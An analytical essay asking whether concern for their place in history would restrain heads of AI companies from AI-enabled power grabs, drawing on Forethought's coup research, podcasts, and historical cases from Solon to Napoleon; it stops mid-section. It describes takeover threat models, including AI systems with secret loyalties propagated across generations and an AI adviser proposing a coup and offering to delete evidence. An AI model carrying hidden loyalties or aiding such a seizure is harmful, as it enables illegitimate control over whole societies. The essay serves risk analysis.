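# Would concern for their place in history stop leaders from seizing power illegitimately?

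## The argument from reputation and what it depends on

People have long asked whether rulers' concern for their place in history would stop them from seizing power illegitimately. Recently the question has also come to apply to the heads of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI systems of their time. An illegitimate seizure of power, or power grab, means taking or keeping control of a state or society outside the accepted rules for gaining office, by force, fraud or concealment. A person who does this is a usurper, even if no one later calls them one.

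Some researchers fear that the head of an AI company could use the company's systems to take over a country. One reply, the argument from reputation, is that such people badly want later generations to think well of them, and that later generations condemn usurpers, so the wish for a good name will hold them back. Critics can object that people may forgive a usurper who succeeds and governs well, or that a successful usurper may be able to decide what later generations read.

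### What an AI-enabled power grab is

A leader needs other people's cooperation to seize a country. A general who stages a coup needs soldiers to obey him, and needs the soldiers who dislike him to believe that everyone else has already given in. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an AI strategy group in Oxford, explained this in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he described plotters who capture the radio stations and announce that they have won, so that each unit expects the others to go along. Plotters still need cooperation after they take power. In Ghana, Davidson said, discontent with one military government spread so widely that the officers handed power back.

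In an AI-enabled power grab, AI systems do the work that once needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the limiting case, in which a small group uses AI workforces to take over a government without any other human help. The profile also describes other routes to concentrated power. Some actors might grow so rich that they could bypass existing institutions, or most people might lose the ability to understand what was going on and act in their own interests. The argument from reputation is much weaker for these routes, because a founder who gains enormous influence within the law has not obviously usurped anything.

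The fullest treatment of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published with Forethought in April 2025. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, a level they thought was far beyond the systems of the time. They worry that leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. They also worry that AI systems could have secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person or group rather than their stated purpose. They name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try to seize power.

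Company heads are on that list because their companies have exclusive access to the best AI by default, whereas a president who wanted it would have to intervene heavily in the AI's development. Hundreds of people now work on a leading model, and any of them might notice tampering and report it. Once AI systems can do AI research, a chief executive could replace those people with AI systems and order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation could build the same loyalty into the one after, and so on until systems with that loyalty control military equipment.

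The head of an AI company could also seize power without having the military as a customer. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company that has built a huge industrial base, and the chief executive orders his robots to make an army of tiny drones and declares himself acting head of state. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written a longer scenario of a chief executive's takeover. A company head also has a handicap, because he has to hide an AI's secret loyalty from auditors and employees, while a president can say openly that military AI ought to obey the commander-in-chief. As Davidson pointed out on AXRP, the loyalty also has to stay hidden from anyone who tests a stored copy of the model with better tools five years later.

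In an ordinary coup, a bad reputation is a practical obstacle because people refuse to help someone they despise. But if AI systems do nearly all the useful work and are loyal to one person, that person no longer has to care much what anyone else thinks, as the interviewer Rob Wiblin put it to Davidson in an April 2025 podcast from 80,000 Hours. The argument from reputation therefore has to depend on the leader wanting a good name even when nobody can punish a bad one.

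### How the reply arises

The argument usually starts with the diminishing value of money. On the logarithmic scale that economists often use for the value of wealth, an extra billion dollars is worth about as much to someone with a hundred billion as an extra $500 is to someone with $50,000. Someone that rich would therefore have little financial reason to take over a country. Motives that money cannot satisfy then matter more. One is the legacy motive, the wish to be remembered well, or to leave lasting effects, after one's career or death.

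People around the AI industry do make historical comparisons. TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, from March 2025, compares the heads of AI companies to the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that "probably too much" responsibility rests on those leading the technology. Because his remark is about responsibility, it is weak evidence about anyone's love of fame.

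Even if more money adds little for the rich, reputation may not be what matters most to them, because power still appeals to them, and so does seeing their own plans carried out. Davidson told AXRP that he thought it quite likely that chief executives would want more power and would use their influence over AI to get it. The prospect of fame can also make people want to win the AI race. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on superhuman AI, lists "extra power and fame" among the things a researcher might hope to gain from being on the winning team, though this refers to employees, not company leaders.

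We found no named author who argues from reputation that the heads of AI companies would not seize power, so we reconstructed the argument from older ones about rulers. The closest argument in the AI literature is an objection that Wiblin raised on 80,000 Hours. He said that Britain and the United States have not seen a serious coup attempt in a very long time, that people there no longer grow up admiring violence, and that naked power grabs are socially unacceptable. He asked whether it is still psychologically plausible that someone from business or ordinary politics would want to take over a country by force.

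Davidson granted that this had some validity. But he said one reason people may not think about seizing power is that they could not possibly succeed. Thinking about it brings no benefit and carries a risk, since people leak their thoughts to those around them. If AI made success realistic, thinking about it would start to have a benefit. To the extent that this reason applies, the good behaviour of today's executives is poor evidence of how they would behave if they had a real opportunity, because almost none of them has ever had one.

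Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, made a related argument. He said company heads seem to have "relatively cushy lives", so they should be deterred by even a one-in-twenty chance that an AI they believed was secretly loyal to them was really pursuing its own goals. Davidson replied that a company willing to deploy the system at all would already have accepted most of that risk, but he agreed that a plotter who was really worried about it would hesitate to push the system into the military quickly. The argument from reputation is narrower than Filan's because it focuses on one of the things people with a lot to lose could lose, their good name.

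### The conditions

For the argument to hold back a particular leader, four things have to be true of that leader:

1. They care what people will think of them after their career or death.
2. They see the act they are considering as usurpation.
3. They expect later generations to condemn it even if it succeeds.
4. They give this more weight than everything that pulls the other way.

Caring about posterity is probably the easiest of these conditions to grant, at least for some leaders, but it does little without the others. Much of the difficulty is that leaders may not recognise that they are seizing power illegitimately. Davidson pictures someone who already has a fair amount of power, wants to achieve more, and keeps taking the next step that increases it, rather than someone who sets out today to plot against the United States. Late in the process, this person believes that the government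 is doing real damage, and an AI adviser mentions a plan for taking over. Wiblin added that such a person could always find a story about using the power for good. The takeover might not even involve violence, since opponents may decide that resisting a leader who controls an automated military is hopeless.

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, Nathan Reeves, who runs a government AI project, fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has future systems made secretly loyal to him. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots and promises "a more rational governance structure". Someone like Reeves could care intensely about his place in history and still not be restrained by it, because he believes he has just prevented a war.

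Leaders have to predict how they will be judged before they act. The actual judgement of later historians and the later public, who may disagree with each other, comes too late to restrain them. Leaders will hold back if they expect disgrace and go ahead if they expect honour, even when they are wrong. The record of how people have judged past usurpers therefore matters to the argument only to the extent that leaders know it and think it applies to them.

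Forethought suggests that many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if they happened to get an easy chance. The prospect of modest damage to their reputation might be enough to stop them. On AXRP, Davidson gave a rough estimate, which he called "very made up", of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. He reached it by supposing a couple of uncertain steps, each with a probability of about 40%. One of his doubts was whether an executive would ever decide on something as egregious as a secret loyalty, which might be "a step too far". Two such steps have a combined probability of 16%. If concern for their place in history halved the probability of one step, the combined probability would fall to 8%, a worthwhile reduction that would still leave a serious risk.

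Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that to predict what a human who seized power would be like, we should consider the sort of person who would actually seize it, not the average person. Because of the same selection effect, how well concern for reputation protects against a seizure of power depends on the people it restrains least. Suppose five people are in a position to try, and concern for their reputation would stop each of them with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. There is still about a 41% chance that it fails to stop at least one.

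### A simple model

A small calculation shows how these conditions fit together. It is this text's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. It counts only reputation, and compares attempting a seizure with declining to:

p[(1−c)G − cK] − (1−p)K − R

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and c is the chance that later generations condemn a successful seizure. G is how much the leader values praise, K is how much the leader would mind being condemned, and R is how much the leader values the good name kept by declining. If the result is negative, a leader who loves fame has a reason not to make the attempt.

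In this example, G and K are both 100 and R is 40. A starting value of 0.5 for p has some basis in Wiblin's figure of about 400 coup attempts, of which 200 succeeded. Most took place in countries with weaker institutions than the United States, where an attempt without advanced AI would surely do worse. The upper value is 0.95, which represents the "pretty foolproof plan" that Davidson's imagined AI adviser offers.

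| Chance of success (p) | Chance that a success is condemned (c) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −120 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −50 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | −102 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | +31 |

In the top row, love of fame discourages the attempt, as the argument's defenders would hope. In the bottom row, it favours the attempt. The result reverses only when both the odds and posterity's judgment become more favourable. Better odds alone move it by only 18 points, and a kinder judgment alone still leaves it at −50.

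With these values the expression simplifies to 200p(1−c) − 140, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of both succeeding and being praised is above 0.7. If p is below 0.7, the result is negative even when praise for a winner is certain (c = 0). At p = 0.95 it turns negative once c exceeds about 0.26, so a usurper who is very likely to succeed would still need to be about 74% confident of praise afterward.

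The 0.7 threshold depends on how much reputation the leader has to lose. It rises to 0.9 for a leader so admired that R is 80 and drops to 0.5 for one who expects to be forgotten, with R at zero. It would be lower still for a leader already in disgrace. The argument is therefore weakest for a leader whose reputation is collapsing, who might also be most tempted to do something drastic.

Other motives can outweigh concern for reputation. Suppose the leader also values holding power, at V points if the attempt succeeds. In the top row, V would have to exceed 240 for the leader to make the attempt. With p at 0.95 and c still at 0.8, a V of about 108 is enough. A higher chance of success makes the leader more likely to gain power, so a strong expectation of condemnation may no longer stop someone who values power slightly more than a good name.

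The model also makes the simplifying assumption that failure is always condemned. A failed plot may never come to light, and Davidson's AI adviser offers to delete the evidence in case the plan goes wrong. If only one failure in five became known and the plotter otherwise kept their good name, then even odds and certain praise for success would give +16, where the original formula gives −40. With these values, however, once c exceeds 0.3, even a successful seizure leaves the leader with a worse expected reputation than declining would have, and neither better odds nor more secrecy can make up for that.

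## The view that fear of posterity restrains the powerful

Niccolò Machiavelli, known mainly for telling princes how to hold on to power, also wrote one of the fullest arguments that a ruler who wants fame should refuse to become a tyrant. Book 1, chapter 10 of his *Discourses*, written in the 1510s as a commentary on the Roman historian Livy, makes this argument by comparing the praise that founders of states earn with the blame that founders of tyrannies earn.

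### Machiavelli on Caesar and Scipio

Machiavelli begins by ranking people according to how much praise they receive. Founders of religions get the most, followed by founders of kingdoms and republics, who rank ahead of writers and generals who conquer territory. People who destroy religions, kingdoms or republics get "infamy and detestation". He thinks everyone, wise or foolish, good or bad, will praise and blame the right people if asked to choose between the two kinds.

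If everyone agrees about who deserves praise, it is puzzling that anyone founds a tyranny. Machiavelli thinks "a false good and a false glory" deceive almost all who do, and they do not consider what they will lose in reputation, safety and peace of mind. He thinks reading history would correct this mistake. A private citizen who had read it would rather be Scipio, the general who beat Hannibal and left the Roman republic standing, than Julius Caesar, who made himself its dictator. A ruler who had read it would rather resemble Timoleon, who freed Syracuse from a tyrant, than the tyrants Dionysius and Phalaris, because Timoleon had as much authority as they did and was in far less danger.

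Part of this argument concerns safety, not fame. Machiavelli counts 16 violent deaths among the 26 emperors from Caesar to Maximinus, and says that good emperors such as Trajan and Marcus Aurelius needed no guards because the senate and their subjects supported them. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because he gives no separate totals for good and bad rulers and has to explain away one or two good emperors who died violently and a bad one, Severus, who did not. A usurper with an army of loyal machines would also have less to fear from mutinous soldiers, so the argument would then depend on fame.

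Caesar is the obvious counterexample, since he destroyed a republic and many writers celebrate him. Machiavelli replies that Caesar's good fortune corrupted those writers, and that they were afraid to speak freely under the empire ruled in his name. He finds a better guide to their opinion of Caesar in what they say about Catiline, who plotted to seize Rome and failed. Machiavelli argues that an honest writer must think Caesar worse, because Caesar did what Catiline only wanted to do. He adds that these writers lavishly praise Brutus, one of Caesar's assassins, because they could not blame Caesar himself.

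What writers said about Catiline and Brutus may reveal what they were afraid to say about Caesar, but Brutus is much better evidence. Writers who condemn Catiline may simply be condemning a loser, as we would expect if success decides how people judge a usurper. Brutus also lost, dying after Caesar's heirs defeated him, yet writers living under emperors praised him. Still, their praise shows only that some writers disliked what Caesar did. A ruler deciding whether to copy Caesar could reasonably expect more admirers than critics.

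Machiavelli also weakens the argument as a prediction. He says that almost everyone with the chance to found a good state turns to tyranny instead, so he is urging rulers to change, not reporting that fear of infamy restrains them. In the preface to the *Discourses*, he complains that most readers enjoy the variety of incidents in history but never think of imitating it. The emperors he praises most held a power that Caesar's usurpation had created. They earned their fame by living "within the laws" and governing well, so an ambitious reader could conclude that the way to win admiration is to take power and then govern as Trajan did.

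Machiavelli also makes an exception for rulers who would have to give up power to win glory. He writes that the best opportunity for glory is to rule a corrupt city and restore it as Romulus did. One chapter earlier, he excuses Romulus for killing his brother. If giving the city a constitution meant losing power, a prince who refused "might plead excuse". Only a prince who could reform the state and keep his position would have no excuse. The argument from reputation requires more than this, because it depends on leaders choosing glory even when they must forgo power.

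### Tacitus on the historian's task

The Roman historian Tacitus, writing in the early second century about the emperors of the first, hoped that people would behave better if they knew that someone would write about them. In the third book of his *Annals*, he explains that he will report only those senate proposals that were notably excellent or disgraceful. He thought the main task of a historian was to record good actions and to make people afraid that later generations would condemn their "evil words and deeds".

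Tacitus is referring here to senators under the emperor Tiberius, who could no longer control their ruler but could still choose how eagerly to help him. He praises one of them, Marcus Lepidus, for softening many of the cruel measures that others proposed out of flattery, and notes that Lepidus still kept the emperor's favour. Fear of posterity therefore works on a ruler's helpers at least as much as on the ruler. An AI-enabled power grab needs few helpers, so this fear would be much less effective against one.

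The classicist William Turpin argues in *Tacitus, Stoic "Exempla", and the "Praecipuum Munus Annalium"* (2008) that Tacitus offers examples mainly to help readers think through moral difficulties. This reading fits a passage in the fourth book of the *Annals*, where Tacitus writes that few people have the foresight to tell right from wrong and most learn from what happens to others. If that is the main use of history, it helps people who already want to behave well more than it frightens people who do not. On either reading, Tacitus was describing what he wanted history to do, and he names no one in the passage who held back from a crime for fear of a historian.

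Tacitus knew that historians could fail at the task. In the opening of his *Histories*, which Dickinson College Commentaries reproduces, he says that once one man held all the power in Rome, some writers flattered their masters, others hated them, and neither group cared about posterity. But he adds that readers soon turn away from flattery and listen eagerly to malice. If he is right, a usurper gains less than he hopes from writers who praise him out of fear.

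### Love of fame in the American founding

Alexander Hamilton called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds" in *Federalist, no. 72*, one of the essays that defended the proposed United States Constitution in 1788. He was arguing against barring presidents from re-election. He argued that a president who loved fame would start large projects for the public good if he expected to finish them, but not if he knew he would have to leave the work, and his own reputation with it, to a successor who might be incompetent or hostile. He did not say that love of fame would stop anyone from seizing power.

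Hamilton was less reassuring about usurpation. He argued that an ambitious man who held his country's highest office, and knew that good conduct could not keep him there, "would be much more violently tempted" to try to prolong his power, whatever the personal risk, than a man who could keep his place by doing his duty. Hamilton also feared that a popular leader could persuade the public to resent the term limit as much as he did. On this view, an ambitious leader behaves well as long as there is an honourable way to get what he wants. A chief executive whose board is about to dismiss him is in much the same position as a president barred from re-election. So is one whose company the government is trying to break up, as in one of Forethought's scenarios.

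In his essay "Fame and the Founding Fathers", the historian Douglass Adair used the love of fame to explain the whole founding generation. Some historians had explained the American Revolution by the founders' ideas, and others by their economic interests. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Adair tried to connect the two explanations through a form of self-interest that fitted the founders' ideas. They wanted fame, and they believed that posterity's good opinion was the real test of a person's worth. To win it, they had to do things that later generations would admire. Even a fault could then be useful, as when John Adams's vanity made him fight for his country's honour.

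Adams's letters to the physician Benjamin Rush, which Adair and John Schutz edited as *The Spur of Fame* (1966), are good evidence that these men cared about posterity. From 1805 to 1813 the two old revolutionaries complained that posterity was giving Washington, Franklin and Jefferson honours that they themselves deserved. They kept advising each other to burn the letters, but they knew that posterity would learn the truth only if the letters survived.

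It is harder to show that wanting fame pushed people towards legitimate government. Schutz and Adair explain the founders' idea of fame through a ranking by the English philosopher Francis Bacon. Unlike Machiavelli, Bacon placed Julius Caesar in the highest rank, among the founders of states, with lawgivers such as Solon in the second. Jefferson recalled Hamilton telling him at a dinner in 1791 that Caesar was the greatest man who ever lived. Jefferson wrote this twenty years later about a political enemy, so his account may be unreliable. But Rush also wrote in 1791 that Caesar's deeds were perhaps unrivalled in history. People who rank fame this way can love it intensely and still admire a usurper.

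Adair also had a reason to like his own conclusion. In a 1974 review of Adair's collected essays, John Wettergreen said that Adair saw himself as the caretaker of the founders' reputation at a time when historians were explaining public acts by private motives such as greed and envy. Love of fame is also a private motive, but it reflects rather well on the founders. *The Noblest Minds*, a later volume of essays on Adair's thesis, presents "a more complex picture" of them, according to its publisher. *Noble Infirmity*, a 2006 article in the journal *Political Theory*, describes the ambivalence of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who gave the classic reasons for loving fame, such as that it encourages useful effort, but also gave reasons to doubt that pursuing it leads to good actions.

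### Solon refuses a tyranny

Solon, who refused to become tyrant of Athens, is a good ancient case because some of his own verses about the refusal survive. In 594 BC the Athenians, divided between rich and poor, chose him as archon, or chief magistrate, to settle their conflict and write new laws. According to Plutarch's *Life of Solon*, leaders on both sides urged him to make himself tyrant, a sole ruler who took power outside the usual rules, because he already had the city completely in his power. His friends scolded him for being put off by a mere name. They said that if a good man took a tyranny, his virtues would make it lawful, and they named places where they thought this had happened.

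Solon gave more than one reason for refusing to become tyrant. He told his friends that a tyranny was a lovely place with no way down, which is a point about safety. In a poem he says that he spared his native land, which sounds like principle. In the same poem he says that he did not disgrace his "fair fame", and he predicts that refusing will raise his name above everyone else's. Many Athenians thought he was a fool, and he wrote another poem in the voice of one of them. The speaker cannot believe that Solon had a net full of fish and would not pull it in. He says he would let someone flay him and wipe out his family line afterwards if he could be tyrant of Athens for a single day.

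The mockery makes the case more valuable as evidence. If Solon had wanted only the good opinion of the people around him, he would have had some reason to accept power, since both parties urged him to and many citizens laughed at him for declining. He said he expected a greater name than theirs. He also didn't refuse for lack of means, if Plutarch is right that he could have taken the city easily. However, Solon was defending a choice that people were already ridiculing, and Plutarch quoted the verses some seven centuries later. They show which reasons he wanted the public to hear. Fame was one of them, but we can't tell from the verses whether he would have refused without it.

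His refusal did not protect the city for long. Plutarch describes a debate years later over giving a politician named Peisistratus a bodyguard of fifty men with clubs. Solon spoke against the proposal, but the poor noisily supported Peisistratus and the rich were too frightened to object. Peisistratus got his bodyguard and later became tyrant. Solon's concern for his own fame could not restrain another ambitious man.

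### Washington gives up his command

George Washington, who commanded the American army in the war of independence, is probably the best-known modern case. In 1782 an officer named Lewis Nicola suggested making him king, and Washington answered that nothing in the war had given him "more painful sensations", according to Teaching American History's introduction to *The Newburgh Address*. By the following winter the army was waiting near Newburgh, New York, and Congress, almost bankrupt, owed many officers months or years of pay. An anonymous letter urged them to move into the wilderness and leave the country undefended if the war went on, or to refuse to lay down their arms if peace came. A few politicians, apparently including Hamilton, may have encouraged the unrest to win stronger taxing powers for the central government.

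On 15 March 1783 Washington made a surprise appearance at a meeting of the officers and spoke against the plan. In his *Newburgh Address* he appealed repeatedly to their reputation. He asked why they would do something that might "cast a shade over that glory" they had justly earned, and he ended by imagining how posterity would praise them for their patience. But he also made many other arguments. He asked what would become of their wives and children, and called the plan a "physical impossibility". He promised to press their claims, assured them that Congress would do them justice, and warned that threats would only delay payment further.

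The speech is better evidence of what Washington thought would move his officers than of what moved him. He was not refusing a crown, because the anonymous letter had not offered him one. Shortly before the meeting, he wrote to Hamilton that he had to rescue the officers from "a gulf of civil horror" that they might never get out of. He was afraid of civil war and, at least in that sentence, did not mention disgrace.

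In December 1783, after the peace, Washington resigned his command and went home to Virginia. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books says that Congress had given him dictatorial powers by the end of the war. The news that he had surrendered them caused a sensation in Europe, where people compared him to Cincinnatus, the Roman who gave up a dictatorship and returned to his farm. Washington cared how his conduct looked. He loved the theatre and trained himself to act the part of a virtuous Roman.

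It is hard to tell how much reputation influenced his decision. He may have lacked the means to seize power, since his soldiers were tired, unpaid and homesick, and he had told his officers that they could not even carry out the plan in the anonymous letter. Fatigue probably mattered too after eight years of war, although a man who was simply tired of power would hardly have come back in 1789 to serve as president. Principle and reputation are the hardest to separate, because both gave him reason to go home. To separate them, we would need a case where seizing power would have made people admire him, or where nobody would ever have found out.

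The reviewer thinks Washington's concern for his reputation can't be separated from his principles. Eighteenth-century thinkers had redefined honour in terms of duty and public service, and they believed people should display their virtue so that others would copy it. The reviewer therefore thinks Adair was wrong to treat Washington's concern for his reputation as a private failing that happened to benefit the public. If so, Washington showed restraint because he had learned a particular idea of honour. Another leader could want fame just as much, have a different idea of what earns it, and behave quite differently.

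These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember Solon and Washington for refusing to seize power. To judge how strongly love of fame restrains the powerful, we would also have to count the people who loved fame and seized power anyway, such as Caesar and Napoleon.

### Lincoln's objection

In January 1838 Abraham Lincoln, then a 28-year-old Illinois politician, argued in an address to the Young Men's Lyceum of Springfield that the desire for fame could endanger a republic. His subject was whether American institutions would last. Mobs had been hanging and burning people around the country, and less than three months earlier one had murdered an abolitionist editor in Illinois.

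The founders, Lincoln said, had staked their hope of fame on proving that a people could govern itself. If they succeeded, counties, cities and rivers would be named after them. They succeeded, and now "this field of glory is harvested". He expected that people with the same ambition would keep appearing, and that maintaining what others had built would not satisfy them. He accepted that many great and good men want nothing more than a seat in Congress or the presidency, but an Alexander, a Caesar or a Napoleon would want more. Such a person "thirsts and burns for distinction" and will have it, "whether at the expense of emancipating slaves, or enslaving freemen". He might even prefer to do good, but with nothing left to build, he would destroy what exists.

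Lincoln could accept that posterity condemns tyrants, because his point is that some people mind obscurity more than condemnation. In the previous section's formula, a 95% chance of success and an 80% chance that later generations condemn a successful seizure gave a result of −102. If an ordinary good name is worth nothing to Lincoln's genius, R falls from 40 to zero, and the result rises only to −62. If R stays at 40 but the genius does not mind condemnation, K is zero and the result is −21. If both are true, the result is +19, and he has a reason to make the attempt even though he expects later generations to condemn him.

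Lincoln said that stopping such a man would take a people united with each other, attached to the government and its laws, and generally intelligent. He did not rely on the man's concern for his good name. The mobs worried Lincoln so much because people stop caring whether a government survives when it fails to protect them. Even a united people would be a weaker safeguard against an AI-enabled power grab.

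Lincoln's claim that the field of glory was already harvested is doubtful. Less than thirty years later he had won lasting fame himself by holding the Union together and by freeing slaves, one of the routes to distinction he had named. The heads of AI companies may also feel that plenty of honourable fame is left to win, at least while none of them has clearly won the race, though those who come second might feel differently.

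A better reply is that the genius Lincoln described, who scorns the beaten path, is wrong to seek distinction by seizing power, because refusing it is rarer. About 200 coups have succeeded, by Wiblin's count, and far fewer people have had supreme power within reach and let it go. Solon expected his refusal to set him above everyone else, and Washington's contemporaries ranked him with Caesar and Cromwell, well above the other founders.

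This reply has weaknesses too. A person has to hold power, or come close to it, before they can win fame by giving it up, so the prospect of that fame might encourage an ambitious person to get into a position to take over and then change their mind about giving up power. Resigning also becomes a less rare distinction each time someone does it, since the next general to resign is copying Washington. The New York Review of Books reviewer remarks that people no longer often rank Washington with Caesar or Napoleon, because he succeeded at everything and has no romantic legend of failure.

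Refusing power brings fame only if other people know about it. The Athenians knew that Solon could have been tyrant, and people across Europe heard that Washington had given up power. But if the head of an AI company considers giving its systems a secret loyalty and decides against it, probably nobody else will ever know.

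## The view that success vindicates the usurper

Some leaders seize power because they expect later generations to praise them for it. They want a good name as much as Solon and Washington, who gave up power, did. They are a harder case for the argument from reputation than the ambitious genius Lincoln warned of, who did not mind infamy. Making them care more about posterity would not make them safer and might make them more likely to seize power.

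### Three beliefs that permit a seizure

A leader may believe he is rescuing the state because the government has already broken the rules or stopped working. Telling him how harshly people judge usurpers would do little good, because he does not think he is one. Someone would have to persuade him that the emergency is not real or that lawful remedies remain.

Another leader admits to himself that he is breaking the rules but expects good results to excuse it later. He knows that many usurpers have a bad name, but he blames this on how they governed and plans to govern better.

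A leader may also think, "My contemporaries will hate me, but later generations will thank me." Present criticism then hardly restrains him, since he expected it and may even take it as a sign that he sees further than his critics. This belief is hard to dismiss as mere vanity, because Solon held a very similar one when the Athenians laughed at his refusal to become tyrant. But a leader who is wrong can reason in the same way as one who is right before his time.

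One person can hold all three beliefs, but they differ in how soon anyone could prove them false. Other people can often check at the time whether the state needs rescuing. They may have to wait years to see whether the new ruler governs well, and a ruler who counts on the gratitude of later generations will be dead before anyone can prove him wrong.

In the simple model from the first section, these beliefs lower c, the chance that later generations condemn a successful seizure. Suppose a leader has a 95% chance of success and believes that posterity praises anyone who governs well. If he thinks he has an 80% chance of governing well, c is 0.2 and the result is +12, so love of fame gives him a reason to make the attempt. If he thinks his chance is only 50%, the result is −45. His restraint therefore depends on how much he doubts himself, and people who rise to lead a company or a state probably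 have little self-doubt.

### Machiavelli excuses Romulus

One chapter before he condemns Caesar, Machiavelli excuses Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, for killing his brother Remus and for later agreeing to the killing of his co-ruler, Titus Tatius. He first considers the objection that ambitious Romans could have cited Romulus's example to justify hurting their own opponents. He thinks this worry would be reasonable if we ignored why Romulus acted as he did.

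Machiavelli argues that states almost never get good institutions unless one person designs them, because a multitude cannot agree on what is good for it. A wise founder who wants to benefit his country must therefore try to get undivided authority, and no wise person will blame him for an irregular act that helps him found a kingdom or republic. He writes, "Though the act condemn the doer, the end may justify him." He reserves blame for those who use violence to do harm rather than to bring peace.

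Machiavelli judges Romulus's intentions by what he did with his power. Romulus at once created a senate and followed its advice. He kept for himself only the command of the army in war and the right to summon the senate. When the Romans later expelled their kings, they changed little except to replace a king who ruled for life with two consuls who served for a year. Machiavelli takes this as proof that the original institutions already suited a free state. He adds that a founder should not leave absolute power to an heir, who may use it for worse ends, and that institutions last longer when many people look after them.

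Machiavelli does not make success the only excuse for seizing power. King Agis of Sparta tried to bring back the city's old laws, and the Ephors, its chief magistrates, killed him as a would-be tyrant. A later king, Cleomenes, read the papers Agis had left, decided that reform was impossible without sole power, and had the Ephors killed. He restored the laws, but then the Macedonians defeated him. Machiavelli still calls his plans wise and praiseworthy, although he thinks the defeat kept Cleomenes from gaining a reputation as great as that of Lycurgus, who first gave Sparta its laws. An ambitious reader could draw the alarming lesson that a reformer should kill his opponents first, because Agis had not, and he died with the name of a tyrant and reformed nothing.

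Machiavelli's evidence of good intentions also comes too late, because Romulus created the senate after his brother was dead, and anyone can promise a senate beforehand. The story is a legend that Romans told about their own founder, so it is weak evidence of how such seizures usually turn out. But it suggests that we can test anyone who claims to be rescuing a state by whether he soon gives power to people who could use it against him.

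### Augustus restores the republic

Augustus, Julius Caesar's great-nephew and heir, also kept a senate. He won the civil wars that followed Caesar's murder and then ruled Rome alone for more than forty years. His account of his own career, *Monumentum Ancyranum (Res Gestae Divi Augusti)*, which stood on two bronze columns in Rome, presents all this as a rescue. He says that at nineteen he raised an army at his own expense and freed the republic from "the tyranny of a faction", meaning the faction of his rival Mark Antony, whom he never names.

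He goes on to say that he refused the dictatorship, a consulship for life, and any office that went against ancestral custom. Once he had ended the civil wars, he says, he held complete control by universal consent and handed the republic over to the senate and people. After that, by his account, he ranked above everyone else but had no more power than his colleagues in office. He also says he set many examples for posterity to imitate.

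Historians also have evidence against this account. *Rome's Augustus and the allure of the strongman* (Vervaet, 2019) points out that raising a private army against the state was a crime under Roman law. In 43 BC Augustus and his allies condemned more than 300 senators and 2,000 members of the lower aristocracy, and killers hunted down many of them, including the orator Cicero. In 28 BC, shortly before he "restored" the republic, Augustus removed another 40% of the senate. When he laid down his emergency powers the next year, the senate promptly gave him a huge military command for ten years and kept renewing it for the rest of his life.

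Augustus also gave up less by his refusals than it appears. An editor's note to the inscription quotes the historian Cassius Dio, who thought that Augustus already had more power than a dictator and that he wanted to avoid the jealousy and hatred the title would arouse. When the senate and people offered to make him sole overseer of laws and morals, Augustus declined the new office and carried out the senate's wishes through a power he already held.

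On paper, Augustus does fairly well by the standard that Machiavelli applied to Romulus. He consulted a senate, kept the old offices and gave up his extraordinary powers. But he kept command of the army, one of the two powers Romulus had also kept, and that was enough to leave the senate without real freedom. He then passed his position to his adopted son Tiberius, which is the kind of inheritance Machiavelli warned against. A better test would be whether anyone could have removed the ruler. The head of an AI company who seized a country could give back every office of state and still control the country, as long as its automated army stayed loyal to him.

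We cannot tell from the inscription whether Augustus believed at nineteen that he was rescuing the republic. He wrote it nearly sixty years later and knew what he wanted readers to think. Concern for appearances influenced how he ruled, but fear would also explain much of his behavior, since senators had killed his great-uncle, Julius Caesar, soon after Caesar became dictator for life. If Augustus cared about posterity, that concern affected what he called his power and how politely he used it, but did not stop him from taking it.

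### Hegel's great men

Machiavelli excused a founder partly for his good intentions. The German philosopher Hegel thought a great man could have selfish intentions and still do what history required. In *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, lectures he gave in the 1820s, he called such people world-historical individuals, whose private aims happen to contain a larger change that their time is ready for.

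Hegel's main example is Caesar, who he says was fighting for his own position, honour and safety against rivals who had the constitution on their side. Caesar's victory made him sole ruler of the empire, and Hegel thinks one-man rule was a necessary step for Rome and the world. Hegel calls this process "the cunning of reason". In his account, people pursue their own passions and bring about a general advance they did not intend, while individuals bear the losses.

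Hegel admits that such a man may deserve moral blame for what he tramples on, including "many an innocent flower". But he mocks the people who do the blaming, such as the schoolmaster who calls Alexander the Great immoral for craving conquest and thinks himself better because he has not conquered Asia. Hegel says that morality and religion are more than means to some further end, but a few pages later he places the claim of the world spirit, his term for the reason at work in history, above all particular claims. An ambitious reader could easily conclude that small-minded people will condemn him now but people who understand history will admire him later.

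Hegel's theory is not much use to someone deciding whether to seize power. Hegel says world-historical individuals had some insight into what their time needed but did not know the general idea they were serving. A leader who claims to be one of them therefore claims more self-knowledge than Hegel granted Caesar. Hegel also identifies these people afterwards, by what they accomplished, so he leaves out anyone who felt just as certain but misread his age. And if one-man rule was bound to come to Rome, it probably would have come without Caesar, so he deserves less credit for any good it did.

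### Napoleon defends himself

Hegel's great men do not end happily. One of his examples is Napoleon, who took power in France in a coup in November 1799 and made himself emperor five years later. After his final defeat in 1815, the British held him in exile on the island of Saint Helena until he died in 1821. He spent much of that time explaining himself to the companions who had gone with him, and one of them, Emmanuel de Las Cases, published their conversations in 1823.

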